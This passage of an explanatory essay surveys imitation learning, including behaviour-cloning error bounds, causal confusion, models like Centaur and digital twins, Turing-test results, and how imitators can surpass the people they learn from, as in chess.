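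DAgger's advantage over plain copying was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program used its guess about one letter to help read the next. Plain copying identified 83.6% of the letters correctly and DAgger 85.5%. A wrong guess changes only a small part of the program's next input, so mistakes create fewer unfamiliar situations.

### When copying is enough

The T²ε bound gives the worst possible result for a fixed error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead study how good an imitator becomes after n complete demonstrations. They analyse the training method that language models use, which penalises the imitator by −log p for each demonstrated action to which it gave probability p. They find that, under certain conditions, longer tasks need not require more demonstrations.

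Their argument looks at whole runs instead of single steps. Consider a demonstrator who never acts at random. Until the imitator first disagrees with her, the two are in exactly the same situations. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is acting. If the imitator would disagree with her somewhere in 1% of her own runs, it will also depart from her policy in only 1% of the runs it carries out itself. The cost of those runs may be large, but it can't exceed the total at stake in a run, which Foster and colleagues call R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss is at most

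8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies that the learner considers. With 2^100 candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most about 6% of R. The number of steps in the task doesn't appear in the formula.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation. If an imitator makes independent mistakes at 1% of steps, about 63% of its 100-step runs contain at least one. Foster and colleagues show that with suitable training and enough demonstrations, the share of runs with a mistake becomes small.

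Their main result assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. The formula helps with long tasks only if the number of candidates doesn't grow with the length of the task, which is plausible when the same network chooses the action at every step. Under these assumptions, corrections from the demonstrator can't improve on plain copying in general, though they can in particular cases. In the experiments, the imitator had the same design as the network it was copying, so some setting of the imitator was certain to match. The imitator's losses did not grow with the length of the task in a walking simulation or an Atari game, but they did in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences needed a more complex policy.

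Foster and colleagues also show that demonstrators who act randomly are harder to copy. The loss then falls only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. People act randomly in this sense if they respond differently to what looks like the same situation.

*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) later tested the assumption that the candidates include the demonstrator, using language models trained on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems. When the expert was a further-trained version of the same starting model, plain copying matched it, and feedback on the student's own answers added nothing. When the solutions came from a much more capable model or from an answer key, plain copying fell well short of the expert. Human demonstrators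 are probably more like the second kind of expert, since we have no particular reason to expect that a network can represent a person's policy exactly.

A demonstrator's slips also make learning harder if the aim is to copy how she acts without them. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that at each step a random action replaces the expert's proper one with probability η. For tasks of H steps, they show that the number of demonstrations needed can grow as (1 − η)^−(H + 2), even if the learner knows how common the slips are and what form they take. With 10% slips and 100 steps, this factor is about 46,000, because only about one run in 38,000 is free of slips. If the learner can question the same unreliable expert about its own attempts, the number of rounds it needs grows only with the square of H. An AI that copied the slips too would avoid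 this difficulty, but it would be as unreliable as the expert.

Physical skills may be harder to copy than choices from a fixed list, such as words or chess moves, because an action like setting a steering angle can be slightly wrong at every moment. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable. An error that grows by 5% per step, for example, is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that changing the learning procedure can't remove this problem, so it studies changing how the demonstrations are collected. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning*, however, gives preliminary evidence that more complex policies may avoid the problem. It also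 finds that the problem is avoided when the demonstrations cover the possible situations well.

### Mistaking effects for causes

An imitator can closely match recorded behaviour and still be responding to the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings well but is useless on the road, where the light stays off until the network brakes. An otherwise identical network that cannot see the dashboard drives well.

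Suppose a driver brakes for ten seconds and the recording contains five decisions per second. The rule "brake if the brake light is on" is wrong at the first of the 50 braking decisions, because the light is still off. It is right at the other 49, then wrong once more just after the driver releases the pedal. The rule scores very well on the recording, but a car that followed it would never start to brake.

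De Haan and colleagues also report results from earlier work in a realistic driving game. One network received the car's recent path as well as the current view, and it predicted recorded driving better than a network without this history. But when it drove the car, it covered only about 145 units of distance, compared with 269 for the other network, and had about 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. In their own experiments, De Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the imitator's input. The imitators then either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as they did without it, or failed completely.

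*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a widespread problem in which imitators learn to repeat the previous action. People who are braking now were usually braking a moment ago, so repeating the last action predicts what a driver will do well, but an imitator that relies on it drives badly. An imitator needs past observations to reproduce a person who learns or tires, but they also give it more ways to confuse effects with causes.

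### Causes missing from the record

In the braking example, the real cause, such as a pedestrian, was visible in the images. Sometimes the cause isn't in the record. Suppose doctors look at scans, find a tumour in half of their patients, give those patients a drug, and operate on them a week later. An AI learns from records that include the drug and the operation but not the scan. It can't tell which new patients have tumours, so it matches the overall frequency by giving the drug to half of them at random. A week later, it checks its own record to see who received the drug. In the data it learned from, everyone who received the drug had a tumour and was operated on, so the AI recommends surgery for every patient it gave the drug to, even though half of them have no tumour.

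*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions and traces them to agents that treat their own actions as evidence about the world. The doctors' choice of the drug was evidence of a tumour because they had seen the scan, but the AI hasn't seen it, so its own choice is not evidence. The AI should treat that choice as an intervention and leave the probability of a tumour at one half until it has evidence other than its own action. To do this, it needs to know what causes what, or to be trained with a demonstrator who comments on its actions. The problem doesn't arise when the record contains every relevant cause.

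Systems that learn by predicting the next item in a human record are particularly at risk of treating their own output as evidence of what a human knew. Writers know things they don't put into their text, and each sentence they write is evidence of that knowledge. A language model that produces a confident sentence at random may then continue as if the author had good reasons for it.

### One record, two models

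Even an unlimited record, with no relevant variable hidden from the agent, may not be enough to predict how the agent will behave in new situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine whether an observer can predict an agent's choices when conditions change. The agent chooses whatever it expects to have the best results, according to its own model of how the world works. The observer knows what the agent wants and sees the results of every available action as often as necessary, which is more than watching usually provides.

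Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients naturally have a certain level of it. The AI then has to treat patients who take another drug that sets their blood pressure to that level. They construct two models that both fit all the observations but give different results for these new patients.

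| Patients who do well | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| As observed, under both models | 40% | 60% |
| Blood pressure set by the drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure set by the drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second model will choose treatment 0. Even unlimited data from ordinary patients cannot determine which model the AI has, so they cannot determine which treatment it will choose. In technical terms, the AI's choice is not identifiable.

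The models can differ because nobody has seen what happens at the new blood pressure to the 60% of patients who don't naturally have it. Among the 40% who do, treatment 0 works for half (20% of all patients) and treatment 1 works for all (40% of all patients). Either treatment could work for all of the other 60% or for none of them. Treatment 0 could therefore work for between 20% and 80% of all patients, and treatment 1 for between 40% and 100%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. If 90% of patients naturally had this blood pressure, the outcomes of only 10% would be unknown, and the observer could often predict the choice.

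Bellot and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test of when an observer can rule out an action. Data from several environments narrow the range of possible choices. But an observer who knows only that something has changed, and not how, can't use any record of past behaviour to rule out an action. They also show that behaviour alone can't establish whether an agent regards its own decisions as fair, if fairness depends on what would have happened had the person affected belonged to a different group.

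Bellot and colleagues write about observing AI systems, but their reasoning should also apply to a human doctor who acts on her own theory of the disease. An AI could copy her decisions perfectly for years and then choose differently from her when the new drug arrives. The result doesn't cover people who choose by habit instead of by expected outcomes, and they may be easier to copy in new situations. It also assumes that the observer has no other information about the doctor's theory, though she might explain it if asked.

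### What experiments add

A recording may not show whether the dashboard light makes the driver brake, but anyone who can switch the light on can find out in a few trials. De Haan and colleagues base their remedy on this idea. If an imitator's input has n features, there are 2^n possible sets of features that the demonstrator might be responding to, or about a million for n = 20. They train one network that can act on any of these sets, find the situations where the resulting actions differ most, and ask the demonstrator what she would do there. This takes far fewer questions than DAgger because the answers are only needed to identify the right set.

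When the demonstrator isn't available, one method lets the network act on different sets of features and keeps the set that scores best. This requires more than observation, because someone has to supply the score. Other methods require less from the demonstrator. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies only the state in which a task begins and uses the results to decide which features to hide from the imitator. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human looks, which show something about what she is responding to. Recordings of brain activity might add more information.

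Experiments can also reach situations that demonstrators avoid. In a task that Foster and colleagues admit is contrived, the demonstrator never visits a state that would reveal which of two policies she follows. A learner that goes there identifies her policy almost at once. One that only watches her needs many demonstrations, and so does DAgger, which doesn't deliberately look for such states. People also have good reasons to avoid many informative situations, so most drivers, for example, never find out what they would do in a high-speed skid.

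Experiments on people have limits. De Haan and colleagues note that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations an imitator gets into while learning. Nobody can ask a dead author how she would have continued a different first chapter. People may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, and they may not respond to a simulated emergency as they would to a real one. Experiments also don't help with pseudorandom functions, which are hard to learn even for an observer who chooses every input.

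A defender of learning by observation could reply that a large enough record contains many accidental experiments. Millions of hours of driving will include cars with broken brake lights whose drivers still brake for pedestrians. A system that learns from all of them has evidence that the light does not cause the braking. This is a good reason to expect more from a large and varied record than from many recordings of one careful driver on the same road. But it works only where the relevant conditions have varied and the record shows that they did. Hospital files from before a new blood-pressure drug existed, for example, contain no patients who took it.

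## How closely do current AI systems reproduce human behaviour?

In theory, an imitator may copy a person almost perfectly or fail as soon as conditions change. How well real systems do in experiments depends heavily on whether they have to match a whole population, a particular person or people's behaviour in new situations.

### Whole populations

Language models are fairly good at reproducing group averages. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a model that estimates how groups of Europeans answer survey questions. The paper measures the model's error by the total variation distance, half the sum of the gaps between the real and simulated shares of people giving each answer. If 50% of a group agree with a statement, 30% disagree and 20% are unsure, and the model gives 45%, 33% and 22%, the distance is (5 + 3 + 2)/2 = 5 percentage points. On held-back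 questions from familiar types of survey, the distance was about 4.5 points.

Predicting the national result for every group would have given a distance of 5.6 points, so much of this accuracy comes from predicting the national result well. Predicting how groups differ is harder, such as whether older people agree more or less often than others. The model scored 84.3% on the direction of these differences, with half credit when it predicted no difference. A conventional statistical model based on demographic data scored 76.8%. Two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, scored 82.9% and 80.9%, and their errors on new questions were smaller than the specialised model's.

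*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) points out that a simulation that matches the population may still be wrong about individual answers or the relationships between subgroups. Accurate shares therefore have the same limitation as Quetelet's crime figures.

### Centaur's tests on new people and new tasks

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the broadest attempt to model individual choices. Centaur is Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on Psych-101, a collection of data from 160 psychological experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. In one experiment, people choose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. In another, they watch a stream of letters and press a key when a letter matches the one two places earlier.

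The researchers wrote out each session in words, including the instructions, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. They trained Centaur to improve only its predictions of the key presses. The new parameters made up 0.15% of the model, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

Centaur's score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability Centaur gave to the person's choice. Lower is better, but even a perfect copy would not score 0. If people chose between two keys by tossing a fair coin, the best possible score would be ln 2, or about 0.69. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing models on the same choices.

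Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task, and Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments used for this comparison.

They then tried tasks that Psych-101 did not contain. One was a treasure-hunting game in which magic carpets replaced the familiar spaceships. Another added a third option to a slot-machine task that had two. A third task used logical reasoning questions based on a law school admission test, a type of reasoning the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training data. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to people's actual choices, converted from the published scores.

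| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

The rows cannot be compared with one another because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers. Within each row, however, the extra training clearly helped, almost as much with the new cover story as with new people. The preprint *Centaur* (2024) reports good results on six other unfamiliar types of task, including moral decisions and economic games. It also reports that people tended to respond more slowly when the model's predictions were less certain. Centaur's uncertainty helped to explain response times better than that of Llama or the specialised models.

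These tests support the transfer premise for tasks similar to those in the training data. The carpet game has the same structure as the spaceship game, and Psych-101 already included slot-machine tasks with more than three options. The comparison with specialised models is also somewhat unfair to them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists normally fit such a model to a person's earlier choices and use it to predict that same person's later ones, whereas here the models had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to.

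### Does Centaur rely on shortcuts?

Several critics argue that Centaur's predictions of human behaviour depend little on the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu report that Centaur beat the specialised models even when the prompt contained only the participant's earlier choices and not the task. When they removed those choices and kept the task, Centaur did worse than the specialised models in some experiments.

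Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They removed only the instructions, removed everything except the key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order to always press J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions alone were removed or replaced. With only the key presses, it beat them on two.

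Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. But using past choices is legitimate if the aim is to copy a person, because people do repeat themselves and past choices are part of the history that a policy responds to.

The false instruction is also a less decisive test than it seems, because the prompt still contained the record of a real participant who had never received the instruction and had pressed other keys as well as J. Anyone asked to predict the next press could reasonably conclude that this participant was ignoring the instruction. A more informative test would give Centaur the instruction at the start and let it make every choice itself.

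Centaur also made significantly better predictions with the full, correct prompt than in any of the altered conditions. This counts against the strongest version of the shortcut claim, which *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) defines as the view that past choices contain all the available information about the next one. That paper divides the prompt into the instructions, what the participant sees, the feedback and the past choices, and notes that earlier tests did not distinguish between losing information and losing a familiar format. Centaur may do worse on a bare list of key presses partly because its training data contained no such lists.

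In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr, a philosopher and AI researcher who took no part in either study, said that the four tasks did not refute Centaur's approach but did enough "to shift the burden of proof" to its defenders.

### Predicting choices and making them

Centaur's main scores come from predicting one choice at a time. After each prediction, its input includes the person's actual choice, so its mistakes don't build up as they could if it acted on its own.

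Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for the first 50 rounds, and the other for the last 50. A participant notices the change and switches once. The rule "choose the same machine as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulated player that follows the rule never switches.

Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play this game and compared it with a simulated learner that followed a standard psychological learning rule. Centaur adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. Llama without the extra training behaved more like the simulated learner than Centaur did, even though it predicted that learner's choices less well. Because the learner was simulated, the result is only indirect evidence about how Centaur compares with people.

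Their second test used human data from the horizon task, in which participants choose between two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and participants then make either one or six free choices. People who know they have six free choices are more willing to try the machine they know less about, because they can use what they learn. Centaur did not show this difference when it played on its own, although its training data included the task. In a card-sorting test that was new to it, Centaur was substantially more likely than people to keep following a rule after it had changed, and to abandon a correct one.

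Binz and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about whether Centaur explores as people do in the horizon task. In their simulations, Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much. Similar rewards can come from different patterns of choice, which may explain part of the disagreement. In another task, Binz and colleagues found that separate runs of Centaur varied in their learning strategies much as individual people do. This is encouraging for the broad view, since a model that had learned only the average strategy would not vary in this way.

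### Matching behaviour without matching the mind

Centaur's memory is a clearer failure. Science (2025) reported that critics had found it could recall too many digits and had superhuman reaction times. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests by one of these critics, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers. Remembering more than people do may make a system more useful, but it also makes it a less accurate copy of human behaviour. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such behaviour to the model's lack of basic human limits. People forget digits because their short-term memory is small, whereas a language model can refer back to the whole prompt and has to learn from the data when to make a mistake.

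Other critics object that Centaur explains nothing about the mind even when its predictions are right. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards a unified model of behaviour, but one without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching behaviour is a sign of matching mechanisms. In BBC Science Focus' *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, the psychologist Samuel Forbes said that studying Centaur to understand people is like studying a cello-playing robot to understand cellists.

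This is a serious problem for psychologists who want a theory. It is not directly a problem for the broad view, which is only that an AI can reproduce behaviour, so a robot that played exactly like a cellist would count as a success. The mechanism starts to matter when conditions change, as in the example of the medical AI and the new blood-pressure drug.

Binz accepts much of this. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet provide a new theory of the mind, and told BBC Science Focus that it "breaks down" on experiments that differ enough from its training data. But Centaur's similarity to human brain activity increased with the extra training, and he sees that similarity as a sign that it may have captured some real cognitive processes.

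Two later studies support the view that Centaur learned more than shortcuts. One of them, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data. The tasks came from Psych-201, a new collection with 208,000 participants and almost 26 million responses. Centaur's extra training improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is stronger evidence than the original three tests, though it still concerns prediction and not free choice.

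In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), a program searched for theories of how people choose between options with several features, using Centaur in place of human participants. The theories it found predicted human choices in ten other experiments better than standard theories did. Only theories found by running the same search on real people did comparably well. If Centaur's choices had reflected only its own quirks, theories built on them would probably have failed to predict human choices. However, Centaur's training data, Psych-101, includes experiments on this kind of choice, so the task was not new to it.

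### Why chatbots are worse models of people

The first stage of building a chatbot produces a base model, which can only continue text. In the second stage, post-training, developers adapt this model to follow instructions, solve problems and be helpful. Using Psych-201, Binz and colleagues found that post-training usually makes a model worse at predicting human choices. Predictions worsened by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason.

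These effects are small, but they have grown in the Qwen family. The loss from training to follow instructions rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people. The losses were largest in language and reasoning tasks. One likely reason is that people make systematic reasoning mistakes that developers train models to avoid.

Post-trained models might have scored worse only because they are more certain. If 70% of people choose A, a model that gives A a probability of 99% will score badly, but its best guess will still be right 70% of the time. Binz and colleagues found that the accuracy of the best guesses had changed too, so extra certainty can't be the whole explanation.

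Centaur shows that further training can also make a model more human-like if the training data consist of human choices. But this may be difficult once a model has learned to reason in another way. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026) reports that the effects of reasoning training in one of Google's Gemma models were hard to override with later training on people's recorded actions.

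### Copies of particular people

Researchers call a model of one specific person a digital twin. They usually give a language model a long record of what the person has said and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park and colleagues used interviews as the record. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), they interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then compared the twins' answers with the participants' own on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and lives. The participants answered the questions again two weeks later.

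The twins' average score was about 85%, but this is a normalised accuracy, which allows for people's inconsistency:

normalised accuracy = (twin's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with their own earlier answers)

If a twin's answers match a person's on 68% of questions, and that person gives the same answers 80% of the time when asked again, the twin's normalised accuracy is 0.68/0.80 = 85%. So a twin with 85% normalised accuracy may be wrong on almost a third of the questions.

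A score can also exceed 100%, because the best possible accuracy can be higher than the retest agreement. For yes-or-no questions with a retest agreement of 80%, the best possible accuracy is between 80% and 89%. An accuracy of 68% is 85% of the lower figure and 77% of the higher one.

In practice, the scale doesn't start at 0 either. On one question about government spending on space exploration, the twins' answers matched people's only 33% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among the three main answers, yet their normalised accuracy was 45%. Twins that knew only people's demographic details, such as age and sex, scored about 70% on average, so the interviews added roughly 15 points.

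Some of those points probably came from facts that people had mentioned in their interviews. For example, the twins' normalised accuracy was 85% on the question of where people lived at 16, which a life-story interview may well have covered. Such facts are useful for a copy, but retrieving them is easier than predicting a decision.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for testing such twins. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions over four rounds. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), these include 279 questions about personality, 85 that test cognitive abilities and 40 about whether people would buy products at given prices. Participants repeated some tasks in the last round as a retest.

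*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins' average accuracy was 71.7%, or about 88% of the retest level, which is similar to what Park and colleagues found. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested, such as the influence of a question's wording on the answers.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) then tested, across many outcomes, twins built from the same data and found a much weaker match. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts was 0.197, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Twins with the complete record were not significantly more accurate than twins with demographic data alone, though their answers correlated somewhat more strongly with people's answers.

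A twin's answers can be highly accurate but correlate weakly with people's answers. If people rate a film from 0 to 10 and all their ratings fall between 4 and 8, a twin that always answers 6 is never wrong by more than 2 points, but its answers don't show who liked the film. Park and colleagues' results show signs of the same problem. On a question about whether men are better suited to politics than women, their twins agreed with people 78% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.28.

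*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of correlation between twins' answers and those of the people they model. The first is calculated across different people's answers to the same question, and a twin does well on it only if it captures how its person differs from others. The second is calculated across one person's answers to many questions. A twin can do well on it by giving the answers most people would give, such as rating holidays above dental work.

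Two other findings from 2026 suggest that more background information or a better format will not easily solve the problem. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers to the Psych-201 records, and the effect on predictions of individual choices was close to zero. However, the models were often given a participant's earlier choices, which may already have contained most of the useful information in the background details. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) reorganised 100 people's survey answers into profiles of their background, how they make decisions and what they value, but this improved accuracy over the raw answers by only about 1.2 percentage points.

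Interviews may be more informative than questionnaires, which would help explain why Park and colleagues found a larger gain over demographics. Their test questions were also mostly about attitudes and life history, which are likely to come up in a two-hour interview.

### Live conversation

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simpler version of Turing's test, in which the judge talks to only one partner at a time. After five minutes, judges thought GPT-4 was human in 54% of cases, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

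Jones and Bergen (2025) then ran the three-party version of the Turing test, described in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), 284 people took part in eight rounds each, and the judges saw both five-minute conversations side by side. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Llama 3.1 reached 56% with the same instructions, while the baseline systems, GPT-4o and ELIZA, reached 21% and 23%.

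If a machine behaved exactly like the human participants, judges would pick it as the human 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so it passed the test but behaved differently enough for judges to tell the two apart. Someone who reversed every verdict would have identified the real human 73% of the time. Llama 3.1 was the better copy by this standard because its score was closer to 50%. GPT-4.5 may have matched people's idea of a human conversation partner better than the actual participants did.

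Researchers have since tried other languages and settings. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish, which the researchers expected to be harder for a language model. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. This is close to chance, but with only 33 decided games, the judges' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 69%.

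Artificial group discussions seem slightly easier to recognise. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), judges were right 61% of the time about whether a group discussion was artificial. Either GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B wrote each artificial discussion.

The judges in all these tests have never met the people they are talking to, so a system can pass by behaving like some plausible person. A test of whether a system reproduces a specific person would need judges who know that person well. *Identity from the Outside* notes that the interview-based twins have not been tested by such judges or in live conversation. *Who are you?* (2026) moves in this direction with a "Personal Imitation Game", in which the task is to imitate one particular individual.

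### Recorded computer use

Recordings of computer use show what people do on their own initiative, whereas surveys and laboratory games record what they do when a researcher asks. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) trains models to predict a user's next actions from such recordings. In one example, a user was switching between a cricket match and charts of a machine-learning experiment. The model correctly predicted that the user would return to the match, leave full-screen mode and look at the charts again. It also predicted that the user would then scroll through YouTube comments, but the user kept studying the charts. The whole prediction scored 0.52 for similarity to the real sequence of actions, and another attempt at the same sequence scored 0.72.

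Longer records have not made such prediction easy. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) introduces OmniBehavior, a test based on long records of real behaviour in several settings, including online shopping. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 overall, and most models scored between 32 and 41. People predicting the same behaviour from the same records did substantially better. The people's mistakes came mainly from difficulty finding and combining relevant details in a long history, so the records probably contain more information than either they or the models used. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

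Developers also use recordings to teach AI systems to operate computers. Most videos of people using software don't include a log of their clicks. *Watch and Learn* (2025) solves this with a model that infers the action between two consecutive images of the screen, such as a click at certain coordinates or some typed text. A system can then learn from ordinary online videos. However, it only needs to learn a way to complete the task, and it can succeed without clicking where any particular person would have clicked.

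### Variety, minorities and new rules

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* found that digital twins' answers vary less than those of the people they represent, and suggests that the twins may rely mostly on demographic stereotypes. If so, a twin of a young city-dweller might give the answer most young city-dwellers give. That will often be right, but a population of such twins would contain too few who disagree with their group.

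Trying to predict each individual accurately can make this worse. Suppose that 70% of people with a given background prefer tea and 30% prefer coffee, and that nothing in their records shows who prefers which. If their twins all choose tea, they will be right about 70% of the people, which is the best possible result, but none of them will be coffee drinkers. If the twins instead choose tea with probability 0.7 and coffee with probability 0.3, they will reproduce the shares but be right about only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of individuals. A developer who selects for the highest accuracy will therefore tend to favour twins that underrepresent minority responses. Improving both accuracy and the shares requires better information about each person.

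Predicting how people will behave under new rules is harder for a model than predicting how new people will behave under familiar ones. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) points out that many studies have tested language models on famous games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, that researchers have written about for decades. A model could do well on these by repeating published results. If the experimenter changes the payoffs or adds an option, the model has to work out how people would respond. A developer can test this ability by building profiles of people from their behaviour under one set of rules and checking whether the model can use those profiles to predict their behaviour under another.

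Much of human behaviour lies outside all these tests. Centaur works only with experiments that can be described in words, which excludes most physical skills. Twins answer questions in a few seconds, with nothing at stake for the twin and usually little for the person it models. The conversations in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests lasted five minutes, so they provide little evidence about whether a system could keep up a friendship or negotiation for a year.

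## How can a system trained on human behaviour surpass the humans?

When the aim is to reproduce human behaviour, every departure from it counts as an error, but a system can improve on that behaviour only if some departures are gains. Some gains can come from the record of behaviour itself, because it holds the efforts of many people and a system can draw on all of them at once. Others require something the record lacks, such as feedback on results. The broad view is that an AI can improve on behaviour by observing it, so it matters where each gain comes from.

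### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose that in a certain chess position, players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A perfect copy of these players would also choose the best move only 40% of the time. A program that learned the same probabilities but always played the most common move would choose it every time. The program needs no information about which move is best, because the players' mistakes are spread over six moves, so no single mistake is as common as the best move.

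Developers can make this change gradually with a setting called temperature (τ). A common version raises each learned probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, nothing changes. At τ = 0.5, the probability of the best move rises from 40% to 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%, and at τ = 0.25 it is about 98%. Near τ = 0, the program almost always plays the most common move, which amounts to a vote among the people it learned from.

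*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows why an imitator needs such a change to beat the best of these people, if they all face the same situations and contribute equally to the record. An exact imitator's policy is then the average of their policies, so its expected score is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best person's.

They tested the idea with language models that learned chess from online games. The training data contained only the text of the moves and the result, never a board or the rules. Three models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The researchers rated the models by their results against Stockfish, a chess program. At a temperature near 0, the models limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The model limited to 1000 reached roughly 1450, and by the usual rating formula, a player with that rating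 should take about 93% of the points against someone rated 1000.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost 0 raised this model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of only about 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote will remove many of the blunders.

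The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random lapses, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. Moves in their data did become less varied as the rating limit rose, though they could measure this only in positions that occurred often, mainly in openings and endgames. They claim only that their method removes errors, and say it provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

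Voting makes play worse when enough people share a mistake. Suppose half the players fall for the same tempting capture, 40% find the best move and 10% play something else. A program that copies the players exactly plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always plays the most common move never does.

Combining AI systems has the same weakness. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the best weighting of several language models' answers depended less on each model's accuracy than on how little its errors overlapped with the others'. The paper cites a similar finding that groups of equally accurate people do better when their judgements are less correlated.

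A vote can also improve on a single person who makes random mistakes. Zhang and colleagues proved this for an imitator with unlimited data, but real data are limited. Sriraman and colleagues showed that in long tasks, an imitator can need an enormous number of demonstrations to learn the task despite these mistakes.

The change that improves the play also makes the copy less accurate. *Otter* (2026), a paper on a chess model designed to imitate people, reports that the model systematically underpredicts blunders and attributes this to their rarity in the training data. A more direct cause may be taking the likeliest move as the prediction, which leaves out rare blunders just as twins that always chose tea left out the coffee drinkers. Choosing moves at random according to the learned probabilities would bring the blunders back and reduce the playing strength again.

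### Drawing on specialists

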